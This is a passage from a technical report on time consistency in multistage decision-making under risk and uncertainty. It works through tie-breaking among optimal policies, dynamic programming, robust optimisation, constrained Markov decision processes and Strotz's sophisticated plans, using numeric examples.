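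They also consider spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of the possible costs, with weights that never decrease as the cost rises. AV@R is the spectral measure that gives no weight to the best share α of outcomes and equal weight to the rest. If a spectral measure gives no weight to some of the best outcomes, and φ is not constant over any interval of demand, there are again infinitely many optimal policies that are not time consistent, because the manager can order slightly too much after any demand that leads to one of the best outcomes.

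The table applies both rules to the example. For AV@R, first-period demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

| Starting stock | Only range and mean known | AV@R with α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | Value 1, with up to 1 wasted after a demand of 1 | Value 0.75, with up to 0.5 wasted after demands near 1 |
| 3 units | Value 2, with no waste possible | Value 2.5, with up to 1 wasted after demands near 2 |

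Extra stock does not remove the problem under AV@R, because high demand leads to a low cost when there are 3 units, and AV@R does not count the cheapest half of cases.

Inventory managers may sometimes accept this waste for a simpler plan. According to Shapiro and Xin, Bertsimas, Iancu and Parrilo showed in 2010 that affine policies, in which decisions depend linearly on past demand, are optimal in some worst-case problems but not time consistent. Shapiro and Xin also quote Delage and Iancu, who call time inconsistency "a general fact, intrinsic in any robust multi-stage decision model". The example with 3 units shows that this is not true of every problem with partly known distributions. But Delage and Iancu were writing about robust models, and Shapiro and Xin's theorem agrees with their claim for the two-period inventory problem where only the range of demand is known.

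### Independent demands with an unknown distribution

Xin and Goldberg's manager knows the mean, variance and range of demand at each stage and believes that demands at different stages are independent. When she plans, she therefore assumes that second-period demand has the same distribution whatever happens in the first period. If she solves the problem again later, she looks for the distribution that is worst for her current stock. Her set of probabilities is generally not rectangular, so her preferences may not even be dynamically consistent.

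In one example, no optimal policy is time consistent. A manager starts with 10 units, and orders are free. First-period demand is 1 or 3 with equal probability, which leaves her with 9 or 7 units. Each unit left over costs 2, so the expected first-period cost is 16. Second-period demand has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2, and each unit short or left over costs 1.

Suppose she has 7 units and solves the problem again. With x units, the worst expected cost of the second period is √((x − 8)² + 4), which is 2.24 for 7 units and 2 for 8, so she orders one more. But her original plan was to keep 7. When she calculates at the start, the worst expected cost of the second period is 2 if she would hold 9 units in one case and 7 in the other, and 2.06 if she would hold 9 and 8. Holding 9 and 7 is a partial hedge, because no single distribution of demand is the worst for both levels.

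The inconsistency arises because the worst distribution can differ between the two branches only after the first period. It does not come from a tie, since the optimal stock levels in the original plan are unique, so a strictly monotone rule would not remove it.

Xin and Goldberg also give conditions under which every optimal policy is time consistent, a kind of consistency they call "a very fragile property". The manager starts with no stock, demand has no upper limit, and its variance is large enough. If orders are free, this means that the variance divided by the squared mean is greater than the cost of a unit short divided by the cost of a unit left over, at every stage. She then holds no stock and orders only to meet demand that has already arrived. Suppose that demand has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and that both unit costs are 1. With no stock, the expected cost of a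 period is 1 under every distribution. With 1 unit in stock, it is 1.6 if demand is 0 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2.

A milder condition ensures that at least one optimal policy is time consistent. The condition is, roughly, that the best stock level for each stage taken separately never falls from one stage to the next, and that she starts at or below the first of these levels. She can then always order up to the next level, whatever demand has been, so solving the problem again does not change her decision. The condition holds when costs and the facts about demand are the same at every stage and she does not start with too much stock. The example with 10 units does not meet it, because she started with more than she wanted.

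Xin and Goldberg also found a problem in which every optimal policy is time consistent, even though the optimal value depends on whether the decision maker may solve the problem again. The two values can differ because time consistency concerns only her decisions.

### Recent work

Later papers often derive dynamic programming equations without ensuring that every optimal policy is time-consistent. According to *Beyond CVaR*, researchers in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning widely use dynamically consistent preference systems to make the optimal policy time-consistent. If they build such a system from AV@R and some outcomes have a probability of α or less, an optimal policy may still be time-inconsistent.

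*Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) treats control under an uncertain distribution as a continuous-time game. Rectangularity lets the game restart from its current state, which leads to dynamic programming equations, and a comparison argument then proves that the value is unique. More than one policy can still achieve that value, as the tie between Safe and Gamble showed.

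Shapiro and Li extend their construction of later rules for a given policy to optimal control, where the rules depend on the current state of the system. They observe that the construction also works for policies that depend on the whole history. Their result guarantees time consistency only for the policy they start from, whereas strict dynamic consistency guarantees it for every optimal policy and doesn't require solving the problem first.

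## How can a time-consistent policy be found when several are optimal?

A decision maker can keep her rules and look for a time-consistent policy among the optimal ones. Shapiro and Pichler prove that at least one optimal policy is time consistent if her preferences are dynamically consistent, her rules are translation equivariant, the reference problem has an optimal policy, and she still has a best way to continue after following any optimal policy up to a later stage.

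To prove this, we start with any optimal policy and change it one stage at a time. At each node of stage 2, we replace the rest of the policy with a best continuation. This does not raise the value at any stage 2 node, so by dynamic consistency it does not raise the value at the root, and the new policy is still optimal. We then do the same at each node of stage 3. By the same argument, this does not raise any value at stage 2. Those values were already as low as possible, so the policy remains optimal from the root and from every stage 2 node. Once we have done this for every stage, the rest of the policy is optimal from every node.

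Translation equivariance is needed at the second repair to keep the costs of stage 2 out of the comparison at stage 3. It is not needed for rules for streams of costs, as in the proof for a unique optimal policy.

A longer version of the tree shows why one repair may not be enough. It begins with an additional chance step, where one branch leads to the tree with k = 12 and the other costs 20. There is also a third option at A, Overpay, which costs 15 in both states. She uses nested AV@R with α = 1/2, so each application gives the value of the worse branch.

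| Plan for A | Value at the new start | Value at the old root | Value at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpay | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Gamble | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Safe | 20 | 12 | 9 |

Suppose she starts with Overpay, which is optimal at the new start. At the old root, Gamble and Safe are equally good, so the first repair may well give her Gamble. Only the second repair, at A, is certain to give her Safe.

The condition on continuations can fail even when the reference problem has many solutions. On the original tree with k = 12, suppose she can pay any amount above 9 at A, but not 9 itself. Every payment up to 12 is optimal at the root, but none is optimal at A because she could always pay a little less. So no policy is time consistent. This cannot happen on a finite tree with finitely many decisions.

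### Working backwards

Repairing a policy from the front means solving a whole multistage problem at every node. Bellman's backward method needs only one decision at a time. Let Vₜ be the lowest value she can achieve from a node of stage t onwards, given her previous decision. At the last stage, Vₙ is simply the lowest cost available. At earlier stages, if her rules apply to total cost and are translation equivariant,

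Vₜ(xₜ₋₁) = minimum over xₜ of { fₜ(xₜ) + ρₜ(Vₜ₊₁(xₜ)) }.

For streams of costs, the expression in braces becomes Rₜ(fₜ(xₜ), Vₜ₊₁(xₜ)). These are the dynamic programming equations. A policy solves them if its decision at each node achieves the minimum there, given its own decision one stage earlier.

Shapiro and Pichler prove in their verification theorem that, if the preference system is recursive and monotone, a policy solves the equations exactly when it is both optimal and time consistent. A policy that solves the equations achieves the minimum at every node. By monotonicity, no continuation can beat the one with the lowest values at the next stage, so the policy is optimal from every node. Conversely, a time consistent policy has the lowest possible value at the next stage, Vₜ₊₁. Combining Vₜ₊₁ with the policy's current decision gives its value today, which is also the lowest possible,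 so the decision achieves the minimum in the equation.

On the tree with k = 12, Safe gives 9 at A and Gamble gives 10, so Safe solves the equation there. The value at B is 12, so the value at the root is 12, the larger of 9 and 12. Gamble would also give 12 at the root, but it does not solve the equation at A. A program must therefore store the decision it finds at each node. If it keeps only the value at the root and later looks for any policy that achieves it, it may return Gamble.

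The equations may still allow more than one policy. If Safe cost 10, both options would have a value of 10 at A, so either would solve the equations. This tie is harmless because both policies would be time consistent.

Shapiro and Pichler apply the equations to Shapiro and Ugurlu's three-stage example, in which the lowest costs in the four final states are 1, 1, 4 and 4. They mistakenly give a worst case of 4 at both nodes of the second stage. The first node leads only to the two states that cost 1, so its value is 1, as their earlier discussion of the same example implies. The value at the root is 4 either way, and the solution is still to choose 1 in every state. But the difference matters for the test of time consistency. If the decision maker judged both nodes by the worst case of the whole tree, the wasteful policy 2, 2, 1, 1 would also score 4 at each of them, so the test would not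 reveal the waste.

The theorem also depends on testing the last stage. Shapiro and Pichler's definition of time consistency includes this test, while the formal definition by Pichler and colleagues stops one stage earlier. Suppose Gamble is the only option at A, and she decides what to pay after learning the final state. She must pay exactly 10 in the first state and can pay anything from 0 to 10 in the second. With α = 1/2, a plan to pay 10 in both states has the lowest possible value at A. It passes every test before the last stage but does not solve the last equation, which requires her to pay 0 in the second state.

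### When the equations are not available

If the preferences are not recursive, working backwards may produce a policy that was never optimal at the root. A useful test case is the milder alternative to nested AV@R described earlier, which applies the risk measure to each stage's cost one step ahead and then averages. Shapiro and Pichler use a decomposition by Homem-de-Mello and Pagnoncelli to argue that this system is dynamically consistent for streams of costs. Their claim holds on the tree, where all costs fall at the last stage, but it can fail when some costs fall earlier.

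Suppose that at A she can pay 4 immediately or 6 at the last stage, and that B costs nothing. With α = 1/2, paying immediately has a value of 4 at the root, because the rule takes the larger of 4 and 0. Paying later has a value of 3, because the cost from A is then 6 with certainty, and the rule averages it with 0. She therefore plans to pay later. At A, however, she compares 4 with 6 and prefers to pay immediately. Paying later is the only optimal policy, and it is not time consistent. No method of choosing among optimal policies can help her, because her preferences at the root conflict with her preferences at A.

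When preferences are recursive, the equations also work for rules that do not add up costs. For example, the household that values a stream of costs by the largest one first minimises next month's bill, so it chooses 5 instead of 15, although both bills give the same value today.

Pichler and colleagues extend the method to optimal stopping, in which the decision maker chooses when to end a process and settle at the current amount. In terms of costs, she compares the cost of stopping with the value of waiting at each node, and stops the first time that stopping costs no more. They also state that no optimal stopping rule stops earlier than this one, but their theorem assumes only ordinary monotonicity, and this claim can fail when there is a tie. Suppose stopping costs 20 at the root and 10 at A, waiting at A costs a certain 9, and B costs 12 whether she stops or waits. Under their rule,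 she waits at A. If she evaluates by the worst case, the value at the root is 12 whether she stops or waits at A, so stopping there is also optimal, and it is earlier. Strict monotonicity excludes this, since stopping at A would then raise the value at the root.

### Exchanging the minimum and the rule

The backward equations rely on what mathematicians call the interchangeability principle. Let f(x, i) be the cost of decision x in state i, and let χ be a decision rule that specifies a decision for each state. The principle, as Shapiro presents it, is that

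ρ(minimum over x of f(x, i)) = minimum over χ of ρ(f(χ(i), i)).

On the left-hand side, she finds the cheapest decision in each state separately and then values the resulting costs. On the right-hand side, she values every complete decision rule and chooses the best. The left-hand side is much easier to compute. With ten states and two decisions in each, it takes ten comparisons, while the right-hand side requires valuing 1,024 decision rules.

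If every state has a decision that attains the minimum, the equality follows from monotonicity alone, because no decision rule can have a lower value than one that picks such a decision in every state. Applying the same argument to values at nodes, from the last stage back to the root, yields the dynamic programming equations.

By the same argument, a decision rule that is best in every state is always optimal overall. The converse, that every optimal decision rule is best in every state, requires strict monotonicity or a unique optimal decision rule. For example, suppose A and B are the states and their values are to be minimized. Gamble is then optimal overall because it achieves the minimum on the right, 12, but it is not best at A, where Safe has a lower value.

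The equality can hold even when some state has no cheapest decision. Shapiro shows that it holds if the rule ρ is continuous and some sequence of decision rules brings the costs arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. In the example where she had to pay more than 9 at A, both sides equal 12, so the backward calculation gives the right value, but she has no cheapest decision to record at A.

### Solving the whole tree at once

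Optimisation software often handles a finite tree as a single program, with the decisions at every node as variables. For the tree with k = 12 and α = 1/2, let v be the value at the root and a the value at A. The program minimises v subject to the constraints that v ≥ 12, v ≥ a, and a is at least as large as each cost after A.

The minimum is v = 12, and reducing a below 12 does not lower it. The software can return Safe or Gamble, depending on details such as where its search starts. It can even return a = 12 together with Safe, although the true value of Safe at A is 9. The policy and intermediate values in the output are unreliable at a node that does not affect the objective.

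She can still use such a program if she solves it again at each node she reaches and carries out only the current decision. She has nothing to decide at the root. If she reaches A, the new program minimises a itself and returns Safe.

With recursive and monotone preferences, the decisions carried out under this method always solve the dynamic programming equations. Suppose a program returns an optimal policy at some node. If the decision maker keeps its current decision and replaces all later ones with the best continuations, the value cannot rise, and it cannot fall because the policy was already optimal. The current decision therefore achieves the minimum in that node's equation. This holds even if the policy's later decisions are wasteful, and she discards those under this method.

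Solving the problem again helps only with ties between optimal policies. It does not help someone with dynamically inconsistent preferences, such as the investor Rudloff and colleagues studied.

### Slack in robust optimisation

In robust optimisation, a decision maker specifies which outcomes are possible without giving them probabilities, and minimises the worst-case cost. Several policies are often optimal. *Robust Multistage Decision Making* (Delage and Iancu, 2015) describes the problem as a game against nature. If nature does not make its most damaging move, the decision maker can then make a slightly poor decision without exceeding the worst-case cost she had already accepted. An optimal policy may therefore include such decisions, unless it solves the dynamic programming equations.

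In a simplified version of one of their inventory examples, a manager observes demand, which can be anywhere from 1 to 3 units, and then orders stock to meet it. Each unit ordered costs 1, each unit of unmet demand costs 2, and leftover stock adds no cost. Her best response is to order exactly the amount demanded. Her worst-case cost is then 3, when demand is 3. A plan to order 3 units whatever the demand has the same worst-case cost, so it is also optimal before she observes demand. But if demand turns out to be 1, this plan costs 3, when she could have paid 1.

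The second plan is simpler because it does not depend on demand. Delage and Iancu consider this kind of simplicity valuable, because exact solutions can be very hard to compute. They show that the general robust problem with adjustable decisions is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. Dynamic programming does not avoid this difficulty, because what can still happen may depend on all past demands, and the values Vₜ must then depend on them too.

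The problem is easier if demand in each period can lie anywhere in a fixed interval, whatever happened before, because the manager then needs to know only the current stock. If the total deviation from normal demand is limited, she also needs to know how much deviation has already occurred. In other cases she may prefer to look for the best policy of a simple form, such as orders that depend linearly on past demand. In a two-stage version of the inventory problem, Delage and Iancu take the best orders at the lowest and highest demand and draw a straight line between them. Costs are convex along this line, so the worst case is at one of the two ends, where the line matches the best policy.

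Delage and Iancu advise using a simple policy only to find the first decision, then observing what happens and computing a new policy for the remaining stages. They call this a shrinking horizon. The manager who planned to order 3 units would compute a new plan after seeing a demand of 1. The new worst case would be 1, and she would order 1 unit.

This advice assumes that the simple form contains an optimal policy for each remaining problem. If it contains one only for the first problem, later decisions may be poor. The software must also solve each new problem before the decision is due, which is easier when a manager orders weekly than when a machine acts every millisecond.

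### Updating what is possible

When she solves the problem again, she also has to update the set of possible outcomes correctly. Delage and Iancu's rule is to keep exactly those futures that, combined with what has already happened, belong to the original set. This rule is the counterpart of conditional probability.

They illustrate the rule with the owner of a coffee stand in a hotel lobby. One unit is 100 cups. A unit costs 1 at the start of the morning and 4 halfway through, and each unit of unmet demand costs 10. She expects to sell one unit in each half of the morning. Demand in either half could be up to one unit higher, but she believes total demand cannot exceed three units, since the hotel has only 300 guests. Her best plan is to buy three units at the start, for 3, and none later.

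Suppose she sells two units in the first half. The updating rule implies that she can sell at most one more, and she has one left, so she keeps to her plan. Suppose instead that she had always intended to move the stand to another hotel halfway through the morning. Strong sales at the first hotel are no reason to expect weak sales at the second, so she may now think two more units could sell. She then buys an extra unit at the higher price and pays 7 in total, whereas buying four units at the start would have cost 4.

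This inconsistency arises because the set she used at the start did not describe what she would believe later. It does not come from a tie, since her original plan was the only optimal one. Delage and Iancu also formulate a problem in which she foresees her later beliefs and buys four units from the beginning. The next section covers this kind of planning.

### Does Pareto efficiency pick the right policy?

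Someone who cannot solve the problem again needs a complete policy that is good from the start. A natural requirement is that no other policy dominates it, meaning that none is at least as good in every scenario and better in some. Iancu and Trichakis develop this idea for linear problems in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*. They call a solution Pareto robustly optimal if it has the best possible worst case and no other solution dominates it. They argue that standard robust optimisation need not produce such a solution, and they propose methods for checking whether a solution qualifies and for finding one that does. *Pareto Efficiency in Nonlinear Robust Optimization* extends the idea to problems with a nonlinear objective.

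Pareto efficiency removes all harmful waste when the decision maker learns the final state before making any later decisions. If a policy overpays in some state, she can correct this without changing what happens in any other state, so the corrected policy dominates the original. This applies to the manager who always orders 3 units, Shapiro's two-stage example, and Shapiro and Ugurlu's policy 2, 2, 1, 1.

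Pareto efficiency is not enough to make an optimal policy time consistent when chance events follow the decision. On the tree with k = 12, Safe costs less than Gamble in the first state after A and more in the second, so neither policy dominates the other. Both are optimal at the root under nested AV@R with α = 1/2. Gamble is therefore Pareto efficient and optimal, but it is not time consistent.

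A time consistent policy can also be Pareto inefficient. Suppose a third option at A costs 9 in the first state and 5 in the second. It dominates Safe, but with α = 1/2 both have a value of 9 at A, so Safe is still time consistent. Time consistency depends on the values at the nodes where she decides, and those values can leave out a saving in a final state that matters for Pareto efficiency.

This difference can mislead someone looking for a tie-breaker. Suppose she chooses the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that are optimal at the root. If every state has a positive probability, her choice is Pareto-efficient, because any policy that dominated it would also be optimal at the root and would have a lower expected cost. On the tree, however, this tie-breaker selects Gamble.

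| Tie-breaker among optimal policies, k = 12 | Safe | Gamble | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | Not dominated | Not dominated | Either |
| Lowest expected cost | 10.5 | 8.5 | Gamble |
| Lowest average of the values at A and B | 10.5 | 11 | Safe |

The tie-breaker in the last row works because it uses the rule she will apply at A and B. More generally, if her preferences are dynamically consistent, she can first find the policies that minimise the value at the root and then choose one of them with the lowest average value at the stage 2 nodes. The average must give positive weight to every node that can occur. If the chosen policy's continuation at one of these nodes were not optimal, she could replace it with a better one. The new policy would still be optimal at the root because her preferences are dynamically consistent, and its average would be lower, which contradicts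 the choice of the original policy.

She then repeats the step for stage 3, keeping the minima she has already found, and continues to the last stage. This procedure leaves her preferences unchanged, unlike mixing expected cost into the rule, because it uses the averages only to choose among policies that are already tied. It requires one optimisation of the whole tree for each stage, so dynamic programming is usually better when the values Vₜ depend on only a few quantities. The procedure is more useful when she already has software that optimises the whole tree and must hand over a complete plan.

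## Can either kind of consistency hold without the other?

A policy can be time consistent even if the preferences behind it are dynamically inconsistent. This happened in the earlier examples on the tree, but it depended on their exact costs and rules. It depends less on such details when the same policy costs no more than any other in every state.

Suppose the decision maker has a third option at A, Bargain, which costs 8 in the first state and 0 in the second. She applies AV@R with α = 1/2 at every node, and k = 0. At the root, Bargain has a value of 4, Gamble 5 and Safe 9. At A, the values are 8, 10 and 9. She still ranks Gamble and Safe in opposite orders at the two dates, but this no longer affects her choice because Bargain is better than both at each date.

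Any monotone rule gives Bargain the lowest value, so she could use a different rule at every stage and still keep to her plan. The same holds in longer problems if her rules apply to total cost. When a policy has the lowest total cost in every state, no other continuation can cost less in any state, because switching to it would lower the total cost there.

This protects the cheapest policy but not the other two. With k = 12, all three options have a value of 12 at the root, so Safe and Gamble are also optimal there, but neither is optimal at A.

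Shapiro and Ugurlu's decision maker had a policy with the lowest cost in every state because she decided only after learning the final state. Such a policy is much rarer when chance events follow the decision.

### Consistency in every problem

Requiring every optimal policy to be time consistent in every problem is more demanding. To find what this requires of her preferences, it is enough to consider problems with two plans, X and Y, that are identical except after one node v that can occur. Every optimal plan in these problems is time consistent exactly when a strict preference between X and Y at v implies the same strict preference today.

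Suppose the condition holds and Y is optimal today. If X were strictly better than Y at v, it would also be strictly better today, but Y is optimal today. So Y is still optimal at v. Now suppose the condition fails, so that X is strictly better than Y at v but not today. Then Y is optimal today but not at v.

The condition also applies to larger problems in which she can paste policies together, by the same argument that showed that strict dynamic consistency is enough.

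This two-plan condition is weaker than strict dynamic consistency, which also covers streams that differ at several nodes. Suppose she rounds expected cost up to a whole number at A and B but uses the exact expected cost at the root. A lower rounded cost at one node always means a lower exact cost there, so the two-plan condition holds. But suppose one stream costs 8 at A and 11.9 at B, and another costs 8.1 at A and 11.1 at B. She prefers the first at A, where the rounded costs are 8 and 9, and is indifferent at B, where both round to 12. At the root, however, she prefers the second, because its expected cost is 9.6 rather than 9.95.

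Her preferences are therefore not strictly dynamically consistent, and because of the rounding they are not dynamically consistent in the ordinary sense either. But her optimal policies are always time consistent if pasting is possible. If both continuations are available at each node, she plans to pay 8 at A and 11.1 at B, and she is later content with both decisions. So time consistency in every problem does not prove that her preferences are dynamically consistent.

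### Revisions that do not change today's value

Cohen and Elliott (2018), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, define time consistency differently. Their decision maker chooses a new best plan at every date, given what she has already done. She carries out only the current decision from each plan, and these decisions together form her actual policy. Her choices are time consistent if, at every date, this policy has the same value as the plan she chose at that date, both judged by that date's rule. She may therefore change her plan later, as long as the policy she ends up following is just as good by her earlier standards.

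Cohen and Elliott prove that, for every compact set of policies, all optimal policies are time consistent exactly when a weak condition holds: if two policies agree before a later date and one is at least as good at that date, it is at least as good today. This is ordinary dynamic consistency, applied to policies instead of cost streams. Compactness ensures that a best policy exists, and every finite set is compact. They also assume that the decision maker can paste policies together, and that changing the plan at one node does not affect the value at another.

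The proof that the condition is sufficient works back from the last date. If revisions from tomorrow on leave values unchanged, the policy she carries out is as good, by tomorrow's preferences, as the plan she chooses tomorrow. That plan is at least as good as today's plan, so the policy is too. By the weak condition, the policy is also at least as good as today's plan by today's preferences. It cannot be better, because today's plan was optimal, so the two are equally good today.

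To see why the condition is necessary, suppose the decision-maker will consider policy X at least as good as policy Y tomorrow but considers it worse today. If she can choose only between X, Y and their combinations, she may end up carrying out X. By today's preferences, X is worse than the plan she chose today, because that plan was at least as good as Y.

This definition and the one in the rest of the report give different results on the tied tree. With k = 12 and nested AV@R at α = 1/2, she may plan to gamble but switch to Safe when she reaches A. Gamble is not optimal at A, so the plan is not time consistent by the main definition. But the switch leaves the value at the root at 12, so her choices satisfy Cohen and Elliott's definition.

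The rounding rules give the opposite results. Suppose that at A she can pay either 8.2 or 8.6, again with k = 12. At the root she strictly prefers to pay 8.2, but at A both amounts round up to 9, so she is indifferent. Her plan to pay 8.2 is still optimal at A, so it is time consistent by the main definition. But she might pay 8.6 instead, which would raise the value at the root from 10.1 to 10.3.

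| Plan, then what she carries out | Value at the root of each | Plan still optimal at A? | Passes Cohen and Elliott's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested AV@R, k = 12: Gamble, then Safe | 12, 12 | Yes for Safe, no for Gamble | Yes |
| Rounding, k = 12: 8.2, then 8.6 | 10.1, 10.3 | Yes | No |
| Ordinary AV@R, k = 0: Gamble, then Safe | 5, 9 | No | No |

Someone who will reconsider her plan at every node needs Cohen and Elliott's version, because it protects her from revisions that she would object to beforehand. The investor described by Rudloff and colleagues lacked this protection. If she instead hands the plan to others to carry out, she needs the main definition.

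Cohen and Elliott developed their definition for investors who look only a fixed number of periods ahead. In their example, an investor judges costs by the entropic rule with γ = 0.1 and looks two periods ahead. She owns an asset that she can sell at any time but cannot buy back. The value of holding it is −0.43 in the first period, 6.17 in the second and −6.83 in the third, where negative values are gains. (These figures use natural logarithms. The published ones use base 10, which violates translation equivariance but leads to the same decisions.)

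She first plans to sell after one period. A period later she can see the third period, and holding the asset for both remaining periods is now worth −0.66, so she keeps it. By her original two-period assessment, this policy has a value of 5.74 instead of −0.43, so her choices are time inconsistent. Over all three periods, though, its value is −1.09, which is better than her original plan.

Cohen and Elliott call choices dependable if later revisions never lower the value as assessed today. They prove that an investor with recursive, monotone rules for the final outcome makes dependable choices if she can always stop investing at her current horizon. Her old plan then remains available at each date, so she gives it up only for something at least as good. If an investment commits her beyond the horizon, this guarantee no longer holds.

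### When people anticipate the policy

Dynamically consistent preferences can also lead to a unique optimal policy that is not time consistent. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) studies a government whose objective never changes but whose optimal policy can still be time inconsistent, because people base their decisions today on what they expect the government to do later.

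In their inflation example, unemployment falls below its natural rate only if inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose the natural rate is 5%, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point. Let the social loss be the square of inflation plus twice the unemployment rate. If people correctly anticipate inflation, unemployment is 5% at any inflation rate, so the optimal policy is zero inflation.

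| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government keeps its promise | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Government surprises people | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| People foresee the surprise | 1 | 1 | 5 | 11 |

Once people expect zero inflation, the government can reduce the social cost from 10 to 9 by choosing 1% inflation. People who understand its incentives therefore expect 1% from the start, and the social cost is 11. Unemployment is no lower than it would be if the government kept its promise of zero inflation, and inflation is higher.

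Kydland and Prescott derive the general condition for two periods. Let p₁ and p₂ be the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ people's decisions, and S the social cost. In the second period x₁ is already fixed, so the government chooses p₂ to satisfy

∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) = 0.

At the start, it should add another term to the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂p₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The condition at the start has an extra term for the later policy's effect on people's earlier decisions, x₁. The two conditions agree only if the later policy does not affect x₁ or a change in x₁ does not affect the social cost. In the example, where i is inflation, the second-period condition is 2i − 2 = 0. Adding the extra term, 2, to the left side gives the condition at the start, 2i = 0.

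The uniqueness proof relies on the assumption that replacing the rest of a plan with a better continuation leaves everything before it unchanged. That assumption fails here. If the government adopted a plan at the start to promise zero inflation and then choose 1%, people's expectations would change and the loss would be 11, not 9. The plan therefore doesn't contradict the optimality of zero inflation.

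Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, withdrawing its protection lets more people use it, but inventors who expect this have less reason to invent. Kydland and Prescott also discuss a government that would prefer nobody to live on a flood plain but will build levees if people settle there. Unlike patent protection, a promise not to build levees remains optimal if people believe it, because they then build no houses there. The plan therefore passes the weak test along its own path and fails only the strong test, because the government would build levees if people built houses anyway.

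Kydland and Prescott conclude that governments should follow rules instead of choosing the best policy afresh each time. In *The source of time inconsistency in optimal plans*, Encarnacion (1993) disputes their demonstration but accepts that optimal plans are generally time inconsistent, because a later optimisation problem always drops some condition. In the inflation example, the dropped condition is that expected inflation equals actual inflation.

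### When a limit applies to the whole policy

Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, gives an example with only one decision maker. A Markov decision process is a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and decision. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) gives the example's numbers. With probability 1/2, the process enters a group of states where the decision maker has no choices, costs are zero, and she spends 20% of her time in bad states. Otherwise she reaches a state y and chooses between actions a and b.

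Action a has an average cost of −10 per period and b has −20, so b is better. But b leads to bad states 10% of the time, and a constraint limits the expected share of time in bad states to 12.5%. From the start, a plan to choose b gives an expected share of (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%, which exceeds the limit, so the only feasible policy is to choose a. If the decision maker instead starts at y with the same limit, b is feasible and better.

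Expected cost is dynamically consistent and the optimal policy is unique, but the uniqueness proof fails because the pasted policy, which replaces a with b, is not feasible from the start. The regulator's 20% limit on the decision tree caused the same failure.

Chong and colleagues argue that a version of Bellman's principle survives if the limit changes along the way. The first group of states exceeds the limit by 7.5 percentage points, so an equally likely alternative must stay 7.5 points below it. The limit at y tightens to 5%, and a is still optimal under it.

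They concede that this answer may not satisfy Haviv, since her allowance at y depends on states she can no longer reach, contrary to Shapiro's criterion. The allowance can also be absurdly large. In another of their examples, a person limits the expected share of time she is broke to 30%. She has a 1% chance of winning the lottery, and if she doesn't win, she uses only 20%. The unused 10% in the other 99% of cases raises her limit after a win to 30% + 99 × 10% = 1,020%. This limit rules nothing out, so she plans to squander the winnings.

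Haviv recommends requiring the limit to hold on every path that can occur, instead of on average. A policy that satisfies this limit at the start also satisfies it later. But in his example no policy would qualify, because the first group of states breaks the limit whatever she does. Chong and colleagues therefore suggest applying limits only to what a decision can influence. Action b is then optimal both from the start and at y. Their change is sensible if the original limit described her aims poorly, but it does not help a firm that must keep the overall average below 12.5%.

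### Adding information to the state

Carpentier and colleagues show that expected-cost problems lose time consistency when the planner adds a limit on the expected value of some function of the final stock, such as a limit on the probability of a bad outcome. They keep this overall limit and change the information on which decisions depend.

Suppose she minimises expected cost on the tree with k = 0, and allows only plans with at most a 30% chance of costing 10 or more. From the root, Gamble has a 25% chance of costing that much and is the only optimal policy. If she applies the same limit again at A, Gamble's chance is 50%, so it is no longer allowed.

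The repair is to include the probability distribution of the usual state in the state itself. At the second stage of the tree, this distribution gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each. If she keeps it after learning that she is at A, Gamble still counts as having a 25% chance, and her plan remains optimal. In general, let μ be the distribution of the stock and let Vₜ(μ) be the lowest expected cost from stage t onwards. Then

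Vₜ(μ) = minimum over decision rules of { expected cost of stage t + Vₜ₊₁(μ′) },

where μ′ is the distribution that μ and the chosen rule produce at the next stage. At the end, the value is infinite if μ violates the limit. The resulting decisions depend on both the actual stock and its distribution.

Without the limit, she does not need the distribution, because expected cost is a weighted sum over stock levels and the best decision at each level is the same whatever the weights. The limit makes these decisions depend on each other, because taking more risk at one level means less is allowed at another.

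Carpentier and colleagues admit that this equation is intractable in practice, since a distribution over a continuous range contains infinitely many numbers. Sometimes much less information is enough, such as the remaining 5% allowance in Haviv's example. If the limit concerns the chance of breaking a threshold at any stage, the decision-maker also needs a variable that records whether she has already broken it. The repair preserves the original plan, but it makes A's decision depend on B's probability. It suits someone who accepts the overall limit, but gives someone who thinks that only the future should count no reason to accept that limit.

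### Plans that later selves will carry out

When preferences themselves conflict over time, extra information does not remove the conflict. Strotz's solution was to choose "the best plan among those that he will actually follow" (quoted in Zhang 2023, *Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?*). The decision maker works backwards from the last stage. She predicts what she will choose there, takes that as given when she predicts her choice at the stage before, and continues to the present.

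With ordinary AV@R at α = 1/2 and k = 0, she knows she will choose Safe at A. Her Strotz plan is therefore Safe, with a value of 9, even though Gamble has a value of 5 at the root. She would pay up to 4 at the root to have Safe removed from her later options.

These plans need a rule for ties. Suppose a third option at A, Refund, costs 9 in the first state and 1 in the second. At A, Safe and Refund are both valued at a cost of 9, but at the root Refund is valued at a cost of 5 and Safe at 9. By the usual convention, an indifferent later self does what the earlier self prefers, so it chooses Refund.

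Without this convention, a best plan may not exist. Suppose she would choose Safe in a tie, but can pay 2e at the root to lower both costs of Refund by e, for any e between 0 and 1. Any positive e makes her choose Refund at A and gives a value of 5 + e at the root. She therefore wants the smallest positive e, but no such number exists. With three or more dates, the convention must also specify whose preference breaks the tie, since two earlier selves may disagree.

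A more serious objection is that all the selves may do badly. Suppose a person can exercise each day, at a cost of 4 that day and a saving of 6 the next, and she always gives future costs and savings half the weight of present ones. Exercising today has a net cost of 4 − 3 = 1 and does not change what she will do later, so her only Strotz plan is never to exercise. But with ten days left, she would value exercising every day as a net saving of 8, compared with 0 for never exercising. Exercising every day remains the better policy until only two days are left.

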